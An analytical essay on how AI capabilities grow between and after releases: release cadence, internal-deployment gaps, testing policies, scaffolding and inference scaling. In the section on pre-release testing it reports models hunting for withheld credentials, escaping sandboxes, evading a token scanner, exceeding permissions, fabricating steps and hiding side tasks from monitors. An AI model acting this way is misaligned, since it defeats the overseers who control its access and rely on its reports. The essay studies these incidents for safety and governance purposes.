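| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – | 150.0 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 | 149.8 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 | 153.8 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 155.9 | +2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | 156.2 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 158.6 | +2.4 |

OpenAI's first premise held up well for the general ability of its own releases in this period, but it is much weaker for particular tasks. A gain of a few points can take a model from never completing an attack to completing it every time, as happened on the UK's Zero Energy range.

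Small steps also add up quickly if they come quickly. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace,

growth between releases = 2^(months between releases / 3.6)

| Time between releases | Growth in time horizon | What a four-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 1.4-fold | 5.5 hours |
| Three months | 1.8-fold | 7 hours |
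| Six months | 3.2-fold | 13 hours |
| One year | 10-fold | 40 hours |

A company that releases a model every seven weeks makes seven or eight releases a year, over which the time horizon still grows tenfold. Frequent releases divide this growth into smaller steps without slowing it. They may even speed it up slightly, since each release brings in revenue and shows rivals what is possible.

Releasing models more often does not give testers more time for each doubling. A doubling takes about 110 days, enough for 11 ten-day rounds of testing and retraining, whether the company releases one model in that time or four. Testers would get twice as many rounds only if the doubling took twice as long.

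Frequent releases do reduce how far a model can move beyond anything people have tried in real use. A company that releases once a year learns how the public uses its new model only after ability has grown tenfold, while one that releases every seven weeks learns this after 1.4-fold growth. With frequent releases, if a problem grows gradually, somebody will probably notice a mild version first. This is probably the best reason to release often.

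Frequent releases do not prevent a large jump if the ability arrives all at once within a training run, because the company has no intermediate model to release. Even when ability rises steadily during a run, releasing a checkpoint from the middle would give the public a model whose alignment training is unfinished.

### Models that the public hasn't seen

A series of small public improvements can also hide a larger one inside a company. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Its staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview 19 days later, on 24 February, and selected partners got the model on 7 April. Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher than Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's own index.

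Anthropic released Opus 4.7 to the public on 16 April and Opus 4.8 on 28 May. According to Epoch AI, these raised Anthropic's best public score by 0.8 and 2.0 points. Fable 5 added another 2.7 points on 9 June. Anthropic's employees had started working with Mythos Preview 15 weeks before that. Someone who followed only the public releases would have seen steady, modest progress.

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because of its hacking skills, though the company notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require this. OpenAI had anticipated such decisions on its 2025 page, which said that if a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might test it in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. These precautions are sensible, but each widens the gap between the AI that exists and what the public can examine.

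In the spring, OpenAI had a similar model that could work on its own for very long periods. In May, OpenAI announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described the model as still in limited internal use.

The gap between a company's best internal model and its public one depends on how often the company releases models and how long it uses them internally first. Suppose a company's models improve steadily, and it releases one every *I* weeks, *L* weeks after that model first works internally. The best internal model is then *L* weeks of progress ahead of the public one just after a release, and *L* + *I* weeks ahead just before the next.

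With a delay of 15 weeks and a release every seven weeks, the internal lead varies between 15 and 22 weeks. At METR's pace, the internal model's time horizon is then 1.9 to 2.7 times as long as the public model's. Releasing twice as often would reduce the upper figure to 2.3 and leave the lower one unchanged. Cutting the delay to six weeks would reduce both figures, to 1.3 and 1.8.

A model that only employees use can still cause serious harm. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use could pose an unacceptable risk of misuse or misalignment, and that even storing a powerful model's weights could be too risky because they could be stolen. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier, forecast them before training, and disclose more about models in development.

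Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also warns that, long before a release, a misaligned model might start running copies of itself inside the company without permission or tamper with the training of its successor.

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Until then, it had mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier RL runs, not every training run and test in which a model used tools. It then began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

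This makes delaying a public release a questionable safety measure. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against such delays unless the company also delays development and internal deployment. Its examples include Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from the public for months and US export controls meant to delay Claude Fable.

The calculation above supports the warning because, if training and internal use continue as usual, a longer delay increases *L* and outsiders fall further behind. A delay still helps protect against misuse by the public. Mythos Preview's first partners maintain important software, and they could use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything like it.

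The law covers internal deployment only partly, at least as OpenAI applies it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act. Its process for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks applies to covered models that OpenAI has released externally. It applies to internal models "in some cases", and then to risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. By that description, until a model is released, the process would not cover the risk that it could help an employee build a weapon.

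### What developers test before the next model

The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview produced some useful warnings. Anthropic reports that the early version was meaningfully better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It sometimes invented steps it had not carried out or submitted mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. But it refused under pressure to help steal its own weights, and in one test it told the user about malicious instructions it had received.

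Anthropic then recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. Several times, the model searched the memory of running programs for credentials such as passwords, and obtained some that Anthropic had deliberately kept from it. It also put one employee's code on a public website against the employee's wishes. In a later test, a simulated user asked it to break out of a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

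During training, the model had tried to get past network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and had succeeded in about 0.01%, usually to download data that made the task easier. Anthropic noticed loosely similar behaviour at the time but couldn't tell how it would carry over to real work. The company admits that it didn't know how much risk the early versions posed when it first deployed them internally.

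OpenAI learned a similar lesson from its long-running model. OpenAI had told the model to post the results of one experiment only on Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for submissions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, found one and made the submission. In another case, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and joined them later so that the scanner would not recognise it.

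OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. When the company replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the ones they missed were low in severity. By 20 July, staff had been using the model again for several weeks with no serious circumvention.

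This is good evidence for part of OpenAI's argument. Real use exposed failures that tests had missed, and the company fixed them before more people got access. It could do this because few people were using the model and it could withdraw their access at any time. This didn't depend on frequent public releases, since a company that released one model a year could introduce it internally in the same careful way.

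Even limited use can have irreversible effects. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. That leak was harmless because it concerned a way to train a small language model in fewer steps, but a leaked method for breaking into software would have spread just as easily.

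Outside testers have an even harder time keeping up. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, notes that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. GPT-5 apparently had the longest documented period of outside access among recent models. METR got the model on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release, and shared preliminary results on 1 August, which left OpenAI six days to act on them.

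Twenty business days is four weeks, and two of the gaps between OpenAI's releases in the table above lasted exactly 28 days. An evaluator who spent the recommended time on each model would have had to start on the next model the day the previous one came out, and OpenAI would have had no time to act on the results before release. Several teams could work in parallel, but fixing a problem and checking the fix would still take more time.

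Apollo Research objects that outside evaluators have often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. The problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so testing that checkpoint could not have caught it. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees, and has begun to do this itself. These evaluators could start testing when a capability first appears, whatever the release schedule.

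Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, came closer to this than its later versions. It required a new assessment after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method, even in the middle of a training run. If a new model was going to use ten times its predecessor's effective compute, the company would have had to test it 40% of the way through. The policy also required an assessment at least every three months, to allow for gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The 2024 version extended this interval to six months.

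Since February 2026, the policy has required a risk report every three to six months instead. If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must also publish a discussion of that model. To compare the time limits, the table uses a doubling time of 6.2 months for 2023 and 2024 (METR's figure for the pace between GPT-4 and GPT-5) and 3.6 months for 2026.

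| Policy | What prompts an assessment | Longest interval | Growth in time horizon over that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Fourfold effective compute, or three months | 3 months | 1.4-fold |
| 2024 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months | 6 months | 2-fold |
| 2026 | Risk reports, plus much more capable releases | 6 months | 3.2-fold |

The longest interval was the same in 2026 as in 2024, but models could improve much more in that time. The 2026 rule also links the extra assessment to release. Anthropic published the discussion for Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began.

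These are minimum requirements, and Anthropic does much more. For example, it tested Mythos Preview continuously during post-training. But if competition or a tight schedule led the company to do only what its policy requires, the interval would matter a great deal.

### Whether lessons carry over to the next model

OpenAI's 2025 page describes insights from earlier models or different training methods as "useful but not definitive" for future models.

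Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) uses evidence from earlier models to assess Mythos Preview. The company believes that Opus 4.6 and earlier models were not good enough at deception to hide a consistent harmful goal across very heavy use. If any of them had one, somebody would probably have seen signs of it. Nobody did, which suggests that Anthropic's training methods don't usually produce models with dangerous goals. Mythos Preview was trained with broadly similar methods, so it probably had none either.

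This reasoning is sound within limits, but each large jump in capability weakens it. Anthropic gave it less weight for Mythos Preview than for earlier models because the capability gap was larger than between its previous releases. The company had also deliberately tried to train misaligned models and found that small changes to its normal training didn't readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment. But it ran those experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are far less capable, and it says this significantly limits its confidence in the result.

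The absence of warning signs is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden them. Anthropic accepts that a misaligned model could in principle behave well for months after release to avoid being caught, but the company thinks this is very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and anything weaker. The assumption that models aren't hiding warning signs becomes a little less safe with each more capable model, and a long record of good behaviour by weaker models can't show whether it still holds.

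Developers can use records of earlier deployments to test a new model before release. In a method called Deployment Simulation, OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. It can then look for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how often they will occur. In tests on several GPT-5-series models, the method improved those estimates and revealed some new forms of misalignment before release. The models also had more difficulty recognising that they were being tested.

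One clear benefit of frequent releases is that these conversations are more recent. But they only show what people asked the old model to do. When a much better model arrives, users give it harder jobs and watch it less closely, and no earlier record contains those situations. The replays in Anthropic's 24-hour review, for instance, didn't reveal the worst behaviour. Replays are therefore less useful the larger the step between models.

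Lessons about tools and procedures probably stay useful longer than lessons about a model's character. A more secure sandbox, or a monitor that can pause a session, remains useful whatever the next model is like. OpenAI also found that when a model improved on tests built from real incidents, it behaved more safely in later use. A stronger model may still get around a safeguard that contained its predecessor, as OpenAI's long-running model did, so developers have to retest safeguards with each new model.

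### A minimum wait before internal use

If most surprises appear when staff first use a model, a developer could test it for longer beforehand. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes making this a legal requirement. A developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short code that identifies the exact weights. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, initially ten and possibly rising to 90. The rule would apply only to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete the wait, and the auditor could allow early use in an emergency.

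At METR's pace, time horizons grow by about 7% in ten days, so the shorter wait would hold a company back only slightly. Over ninety days, they grow by a factor of 1.8. The post also mentions a much stricter idea from the AI Futures Project, under which companies could do AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. Those models would have time horizons less than a fifth as long as those of the newest models.

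A ten-day wait would have eased the time pressure on Anthropic's review, but it would have done less to vary the tests that a small group runs. Some monitored use by a gradually growing number of employees would still be necessary after the wait.

The proposal lets a company continue training while a checkpoint waits. annawang considered blocking training as well, but rejected the idea because developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing and, as with a limit on pretraining loss, would accumulate unused methods that could make the jump to the next model much larger.

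The waiting-period rule would still allow a company to give a model tools during safety tests from the first day. The Hugging Face break-in happened during such a test, so the rule would not have stopped it.

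## Gains after release from prompts, tools and fine-tuning

After release, thousands of people try prompts, tools and software that the developer's testers didn't, and some get much better results from the same weights.

### How a model with fixed weights can do more

A language model by itself only turns one piece of text into another. A better prompt can improve its answers, for example by including a few solved problems or asking the model to reason step by step. Tools let the model search the web, run code or use a calculator. Memory lets it look up notes from earlier in a job. Users can also have the model write many answers and pick the best one.

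Scaffolding, which many researchers call a "harness", connects these parts. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes it as everything that determines how a fixed model receives a task, acts, checks its work and delivers an answer. In *SIA* (2026), an AI agent built scaffolding for a model that was writing code for graphics chips. The agent added a program that turned compiler errors into organised feedback on what to fix.

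Simple feedback of this kind can have a large effect on long tasks. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time completes the whole task 11% of the time. Scaffolding could detect a failed step and allow one more try. If the tries are independent, each step then succeeds 96% of the time and the whole task 66% of the time, even though the model is no better at any single attempt.

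Models can also improve their own scaffolding. In *Self-Harness*, a model works through a set of tasks, and the software groups its failures by type. The same model then proposes small changes to its instructions or tools, and the software keeps those that pass its tests. The model's weights and the scoring stay fixed.

Giving a model written notes doesn't always improve its performance. *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (2026) studied a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, using notes that a teacher model wrote after reading records of Qwen's work. To test whether the records mattered, the researchers also ran the same search for notes with the records' contents withheld. They could not show that the notes improved performance in simulated customer-service conversations for a shop.

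Fine-tuning goes further than prompts and tools because it changes the model's weights. Users can fine-tune some models through the developer's service, and they can fine-tune a model however they like if its weights are published.

### Measuring a gain in training compute

It is hard to say whether ten extra points on a mathematics test are worth more than ten on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement. If a model trained with compute *C* scores as well with the enhancement as a plain model trained with compute *C*′, then

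compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

They sorted enhancements into five types and estimated the gains from other researchers' published results. The table gives one example of each type. The last column compares the cost of running the model with and without the enhancement.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
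| Tools | GPT-3 learns to use a web browser | over 13 | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent explores and compares many possible actions | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| Choosing among answers | A second model rates 100 solutions | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better fine-tuning data | A small model learns from a larger one's explanations | about 10 | about 2.5% | unchanged |

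Most of the surveyed enhancements had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Their one-time cost was usually below 1% of the original training compute. The survey put the compute cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Training compute was growing about fivefold a year, so a gain of 5 improved performance on the task in question roughly as much as a year of that growth would.

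Toolformer, a 2023 model that uses a calculator, a search engine and three other tools, is an example of how the calculation works. Its base model has about 6 billion weights and took 1.5 × 10²² operations to train. Fine-tuning it to use the tools covered about 262 million tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that is about 10¹⁹ operations, less than a thousandth of the original training. Toolformer then beat GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Dividing GPT-3's training operations by the base model's gives a gain of about 20.

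On other question-answering tests, Toolformer beat a model trained with only seven times its compute. In translation it hardly improved, even though one of its tools was a translator. So the gain from tools was equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 1 to more than 20, depending on the task.

Even the figure of 20 may be too high. The definition assumes that developers trained both models as efficiently as possible, but GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight. About 20 tokens per weight is closer to the best use of compute, so a better-trained model could have matched GPT-3 with fewer operations. Davidson and colleagues say they don't have high confidence in any individual estimate, only in the general picture.

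The unit also can't be used in the cases that matter most for safety, where a plain model can't do the task at all, because there is no amount of training compute to compare with. One of their examples is an agent built on GPT-4 that could search the web, read the manual for a laboratory robot and carry out chemical syntheses. Without the extra software and hardware, GPT-4 could only have written about chemistry.

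Ordinary training now produces some of the early gains. Reasoning models work step by step without being asked, so a prompt telling them to do so adds little. When outsiders discover an enhancement after one release, developers may build it into the next model. Their tests will then measure it, but can still miss enhancements that outsiders discover later.

### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers get a model to do and what it can do with the best help available. In 2024, METR, formerly ARC Evals, tried to measure this gap for GPT-4 by running several versions of the model on 195 fairly easy agent tasks, such as repairing a server or building a simple website.

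GPT-4's base model succeeded 5% of the time. After OpenAI's post-training, the June 2023 version succeeded 30% of the time with the same simple scaffolding. METR then added better tools, improved the prompts and had the model propose eight actions at every step. A second model, trained on almost 9,000 human ratings, chose among them. These changes raised the success rate only to 38%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

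This result was reassuring about how much outsiders could add, since most of the gain had come from the developer. But the team could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and thought that full access to the weights might have produced substantially stronger results. It also expected that much more improvement was possible. Two popular agent programs did worse than METR's simplest agent program, so scaffolding can also make a model look weaker than it is.

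Later comparisons found larger differences. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with a weak set-up and 62.2% with a strong one. *Mingbird* (2026) reports that the choice of scaffolding changed one model's score by up to 28 points in an experiment with five models and three kinds of scaffolding on GAIA, a test for AI assistants. It also mentions a study of frontier models in which changing the scaffolding changed which model came first.

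More elaborate scaffolding isn't always better. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's published programming scores range from 23.2% with a general agent to 38.8% with Agentless, a deliberately narrow program. It finds much less variation for newer models on the same kind of task, with companies' own scaffolding typically beating the best open-source scaffolding by two to four points. Many people have spent years tuning software for these programming tests, so these results are probably a poor guide to tasks that few people have tried, including most dangerous ones.

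Scaffolding may bring out abilities the model already has or extend the range of tasks it can do. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) examined this question by giving models many attempts at each task, much like the reinforcement learning studies described earlier. On the first attempt, better scaffolding sometimes helped more than a larger model or extra inference compute. With more attempts, that advantage could reverse, and good average scores sometimes hid poor results on the hardest tasks. Some of the gain was therefore greater reliability on tasks the models could already do with enough attempts, which still matters to someone who needs a task to work the first time.

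A badly chosen starting point can also make a gain look larger than it is. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open model, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) explains that the unedited model had been repeating itself on 93% of the problems until it ran out of space. The unedited model already scored between 44% and 52% with its long reasoning mode switched off, which is the default.

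### The same model at 70% and 100%

The clearest recent example of a difference between set-ups comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Scores depend on how many moves a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, is unrelated to METR, which used to be called ARC Evals.

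*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in ARC Prize's standard set-up and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. The standard set-up is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it grows too long.

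Extra computing power doesn't explain the difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the previous model scored 62.7% for about $26,000 in the standard set-up and 99.9% for about $19,000 in the adapted one. With reasoning turned off, it still scored 96.7% in the adapted set-up, far above its best standard score. Retaining earlier findings evidently helped more than doing more reasoning about each move.

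The two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra show that a tester with an unsuitable set-up can badly underestimate a model, but they don't show that the model improved after release. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the model and its 100% score under the same date, 17 November. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and its own products provide it, so in a sense the adapted set-up restores what the standard one removes.

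GPT-5.6 Sol provides better evidence of a gain after release. ARC Prize lists the model under 9 July 2026 with a score of 7.8% on its hidden games. It scored 13.3% on the 25 public games. On 29 July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the standard software threw away the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. After OpenAI changed two settings, the model scored 38.3% on the public games and wrote a sixth as much text.

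Customers using ChatGPT already had both settings, so that day mainly changed what people knew about the model. But an outside team also built a new method. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 95.4% on the public games. The method reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which raised the score somewhat. The team could also study the public games in advance. But these two advantages can't account for most of the 82-point gain.

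Claude Opus 5's score also rose after release. It was 30.2% when Anthropic released the model on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). NVIDIA reports that its agent system reached 100% using the model, and Strands Agents got 99.95% with open-source scaffolding.

Gains like these can come within weeks of a model's release. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Two weeks later, The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported that the startup Poetiq had used GPT-5.2 to score 75% on the public questions of an older ARC test, about 15 points above the previous best. Poetiq had changed only the prompt and the surrounding code, and each task cost less than $8.

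ARC-AGI-3 is unusually well suited to scaffolding, however. Its games have fixed rules and definite endings, so a program that captures the rules can plan a perfect solution. A model can't check its plans as easily in a company network with human defenders. Memory also helps a lot in these games, so a standard set-up that limits it leaves unusually large room for improvement.

### Whether a safety margin covers later gains

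Davidson and colleagues and METR both suggested that developers allow for later gains with a safety margin, treating a model as dangerous before its test scores reach the dangerous level. For example, if a 50% success rate on some attack would be unacceptable, a margin of 30 percentage points means adding safeguards once a model succeeds 20% of the time.

The measurements above give some idea of whether 30 points would be enough:

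| Model | Test | Weaker set-up | Stronger set-up | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | METR's agent tasks | 30% | 38% | 8 |
| GPT-4o | Programming | 23.2% | 38.8% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 33% | 62.2% | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, two settings | ARC-AGI-3, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, outside scaffolding | ARC-AGI-3, public games | 13.3% | 95.4% | 82 |
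| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, hidden games | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% | 100% | 30 |

The margin would have covered five of the seven, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-6.2 Astra come very close to the limit. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the maximum score, so it could not have gained more. The margin would have been far too small for GPT-5.6 Sol with outside scaffolding. No reasonable margin would have been enough in that case, because a developer who allowed for 82 points would have to treat nearly every model as dangerous in every area.

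Percentage points are also a poor unit for the margin on tasks with many steps. In the ten-step example, testers without the retry software would measure a success rate of 11%. If they added a 30-point margin, they would plan for 41%, but users with the software would get 66%.

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a fourfold increase in training compute, at least on the tasks they helped with. A single enhancement could therefore use up the whole fourfold interval in Anthropic's 2023 policy. Researchers have often combined several enhancements, although nobody knows how far their gains add up.

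The size of the margin needed depends mostly on how hard the testers tried. If they used the best scaffolding available, outsiders have less left to find. Published research sets a poor standard. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites an audit of 4,766 papers that evaluated language models, in which the median paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier on Epoch's index at the time of testing. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, that is about nine months of progress. Frontier developers presumably do better with their own models, but they can't try everything.

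Developers can also ask their own staff what they expect. Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview, and four gave even odds that three months of work on scaffolding would make the model equal to an entry-level researcher. If the other 14 had thought it impossible, the average estimate would still be 11%. These are opinions from a small group, but the group knew the model well, and an 11% chance of reaching such an important threshold would justify testing again within those three months.

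A margin therefore seems useful against ordinary improvements, provided the first tests were thorough and the developer repeats them with whatever scaffolding has become popular. But someone could still find a much better method.

### Hosted and published weights

A developer's options for responding to such a discovery depend on who holds the weights. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, every request passes through them, so the developer can look for signs of the new method, add a classifier that blocks it, limit each account's usage, or withdraw the model. It can also remove features that the method depends on. In the ARC-AGI-3 example, the setting that preserves a model's private reasoning is part of OpenAI's service, so the company could switch it off for suspicious accounts.

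These powers have limits. The developer sees the text going in and out but not the user's software, so it may not realise that a hundred harmless-looking requests belong to one attack. A user can also split the work among several companies' models. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses depend on would be expensive, so the developer might hesitate while the damage continued. Fine-tuning is easier to control on hosted models, since the developer can inspect the training examples and test the result before anyone uses it.

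A developer has none of these options once it has published a model's weights. It can release a safer successor, but people can keep the old model and go on improving it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows how much outsiders can do with the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion weights. Frieder removed parts of the network and stored much of the rest at low precision so that the model would run on very little hardware. He added agents that write and test programs and keep files of the rules they have confirmed. For one entry in each competition, he also trained the weights further with reinforcement learning.

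This system scored 75.6% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, running for nine hours on a single workstation chip without an internet connection. Frieder credits many separate choices, none of them decisive. Such gains are hard to anticipate because a developer testing each technique separately would have seen only a small effect from any of them.

Scaffolding spreads in the same way as published weights, and nobody can recall a method once it is published. Faisal reports that all the winning entries in the 2026 ARC Prize competition are open source and run offline. If a published method makes a hosted model dangerous, the developer can change the model or restrict its use, but if the model's weights are also public, both the model and the method remain permanently available. Users can also remove a published model's safety training with a small amount of fine-tuning, as described earlier.

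### Whether alignment results carry over

New scaffolding can change how a model behaves as well as what it can do. Direct evidence on this is scarce, but it gives reason for caution. In Anthropic's reward hacking experiments, the good behaviour a model learned in conversation didn't carry over to its work with tools. Moving a chatbot into an agent program involves the same switch from conversation to tool use.

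A model's results on one alignment test may also be a poor guide to its results on another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, that gives a model a very hard or impossible task and measures whether it exceeds its permissions. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permissions 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. This large improvement is in the model itself, but it applies only to the kind of situation in that test.

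Opinions of the later GPT-6.2 Astra differ sharply. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the model as very capable but poor at understanding what users want, and says it tends to expand its task and to please automated graders. Yet the same article quotes SemiAnalysis, which gave the model an alignment score of 37.6% on a test of office work, four times the previous best. It did well largely because it asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Both assessments can be true if the model's behaviour depends on the kind of job and the instructions around it.

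Memory features could cause a model to lose instructions. When a conversation grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary. If a user says at the start that the model must never contact customers, and the summary leaves this out, the model will carry on without the rule. An alignment test run in one short session can't reveal this failure.

Scaffolding that rewrites itself could also remove its own safety rules. A system like *Self-Harness* keeps the changes that help the model complete its tasks. An instruction to ask a person before deleting files slows the work and may lower the score, so the system could remove it without any harmful intent. Developers can prevent this by keeping safety rules where the model can't edit them, and by including some tasks in which the right action is to stop and ask.

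Developers can also repeat a short set of alignment tests in the most widely used scaffolding, as they would for a new model. ARC Prize made one such informal check when it ran GPT-6 Astra in an experimental set-up that let the model write and run its own code. The model built a small library of tools for each game, including separate programs for mazes, combat and moving guards. ARC Prize saw no sign that it tried to break out of its sandbox. A model has little reason to try this in a puzzle game, so the check would be more informative on tasks where breaking out would help.

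## Gains after release from more inference compute

A user can also improve a model's results by using more computing power on each task. This usually takes no engineering. Anthropic's customers, for instance, can choose a model's effort level for each request.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A user can spend the extra inference compute in two ways. The model can work for longer on one attempt, which lets it explore, check its work and recover from mistakes. Or it can make many separate attempts, and a person or program then picks the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the *k* attempts are independent,

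chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An attempt that works only 2% of the time therefore becomes a fairly safe bet over 100 tries:

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that lacks the knowledge a task needs will lack it on every attempt. Suppose a model has a 4% chance per attempt of solving each task in half of a set, and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate per attempt is still 2%, but 100 attempts at each task will solve only about 49% of the tasks.

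Somebody also has to recognise a right answer. If nobody can, picking one of the 100 at random brings the chance of success back to 2%. An imperfect checker helps only partly. If it accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, about seven of the 100 attempts will pass, and only two of those will be right.

Two studies from 2024 made the approach well known. Brown and colleagues tested an open model on real software faults and found that the share it solved at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. On math problems without an automatic checker, their methods for choosing an answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts. Snell and colleagues found that a small model using inference compute well could beat one 14 times larger on problems the small model could sometimes solve.

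More recently, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models answer repeatedly within one long run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the extra answers raised scores by 25 percentage points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, and by nine when it didn't. Separate attempts helped most with questions of this kind and least with tasks where the model works on a computer and can build on what it has already done.

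### A smooth curve that a buyer can climb in a day

In March 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular published results from hacking tasks with unusually large token budgets. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of tokens raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. The success rate would rise by about five points with each of the 4.6 doublings, without a sudden jump.

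A buyer can make all those doublings at once, because they require money but no training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that ten times more inference compute improves performance about as much as three to ten times more pretraining compute. By that estimate, a customer who spends 100 times more on inference tomorrow would get the equivalent of 9 to 100 times more pretraining compute. Developers who increase training compute fivefold a year would need 1.4 to 2.9 years to achieve the same increase. The gain can therefore be sudden, even though performance rises gradually with the number of tokens used. Ord notes, however, that performance often levels off after inference compute has grown a few orders of magnitude.

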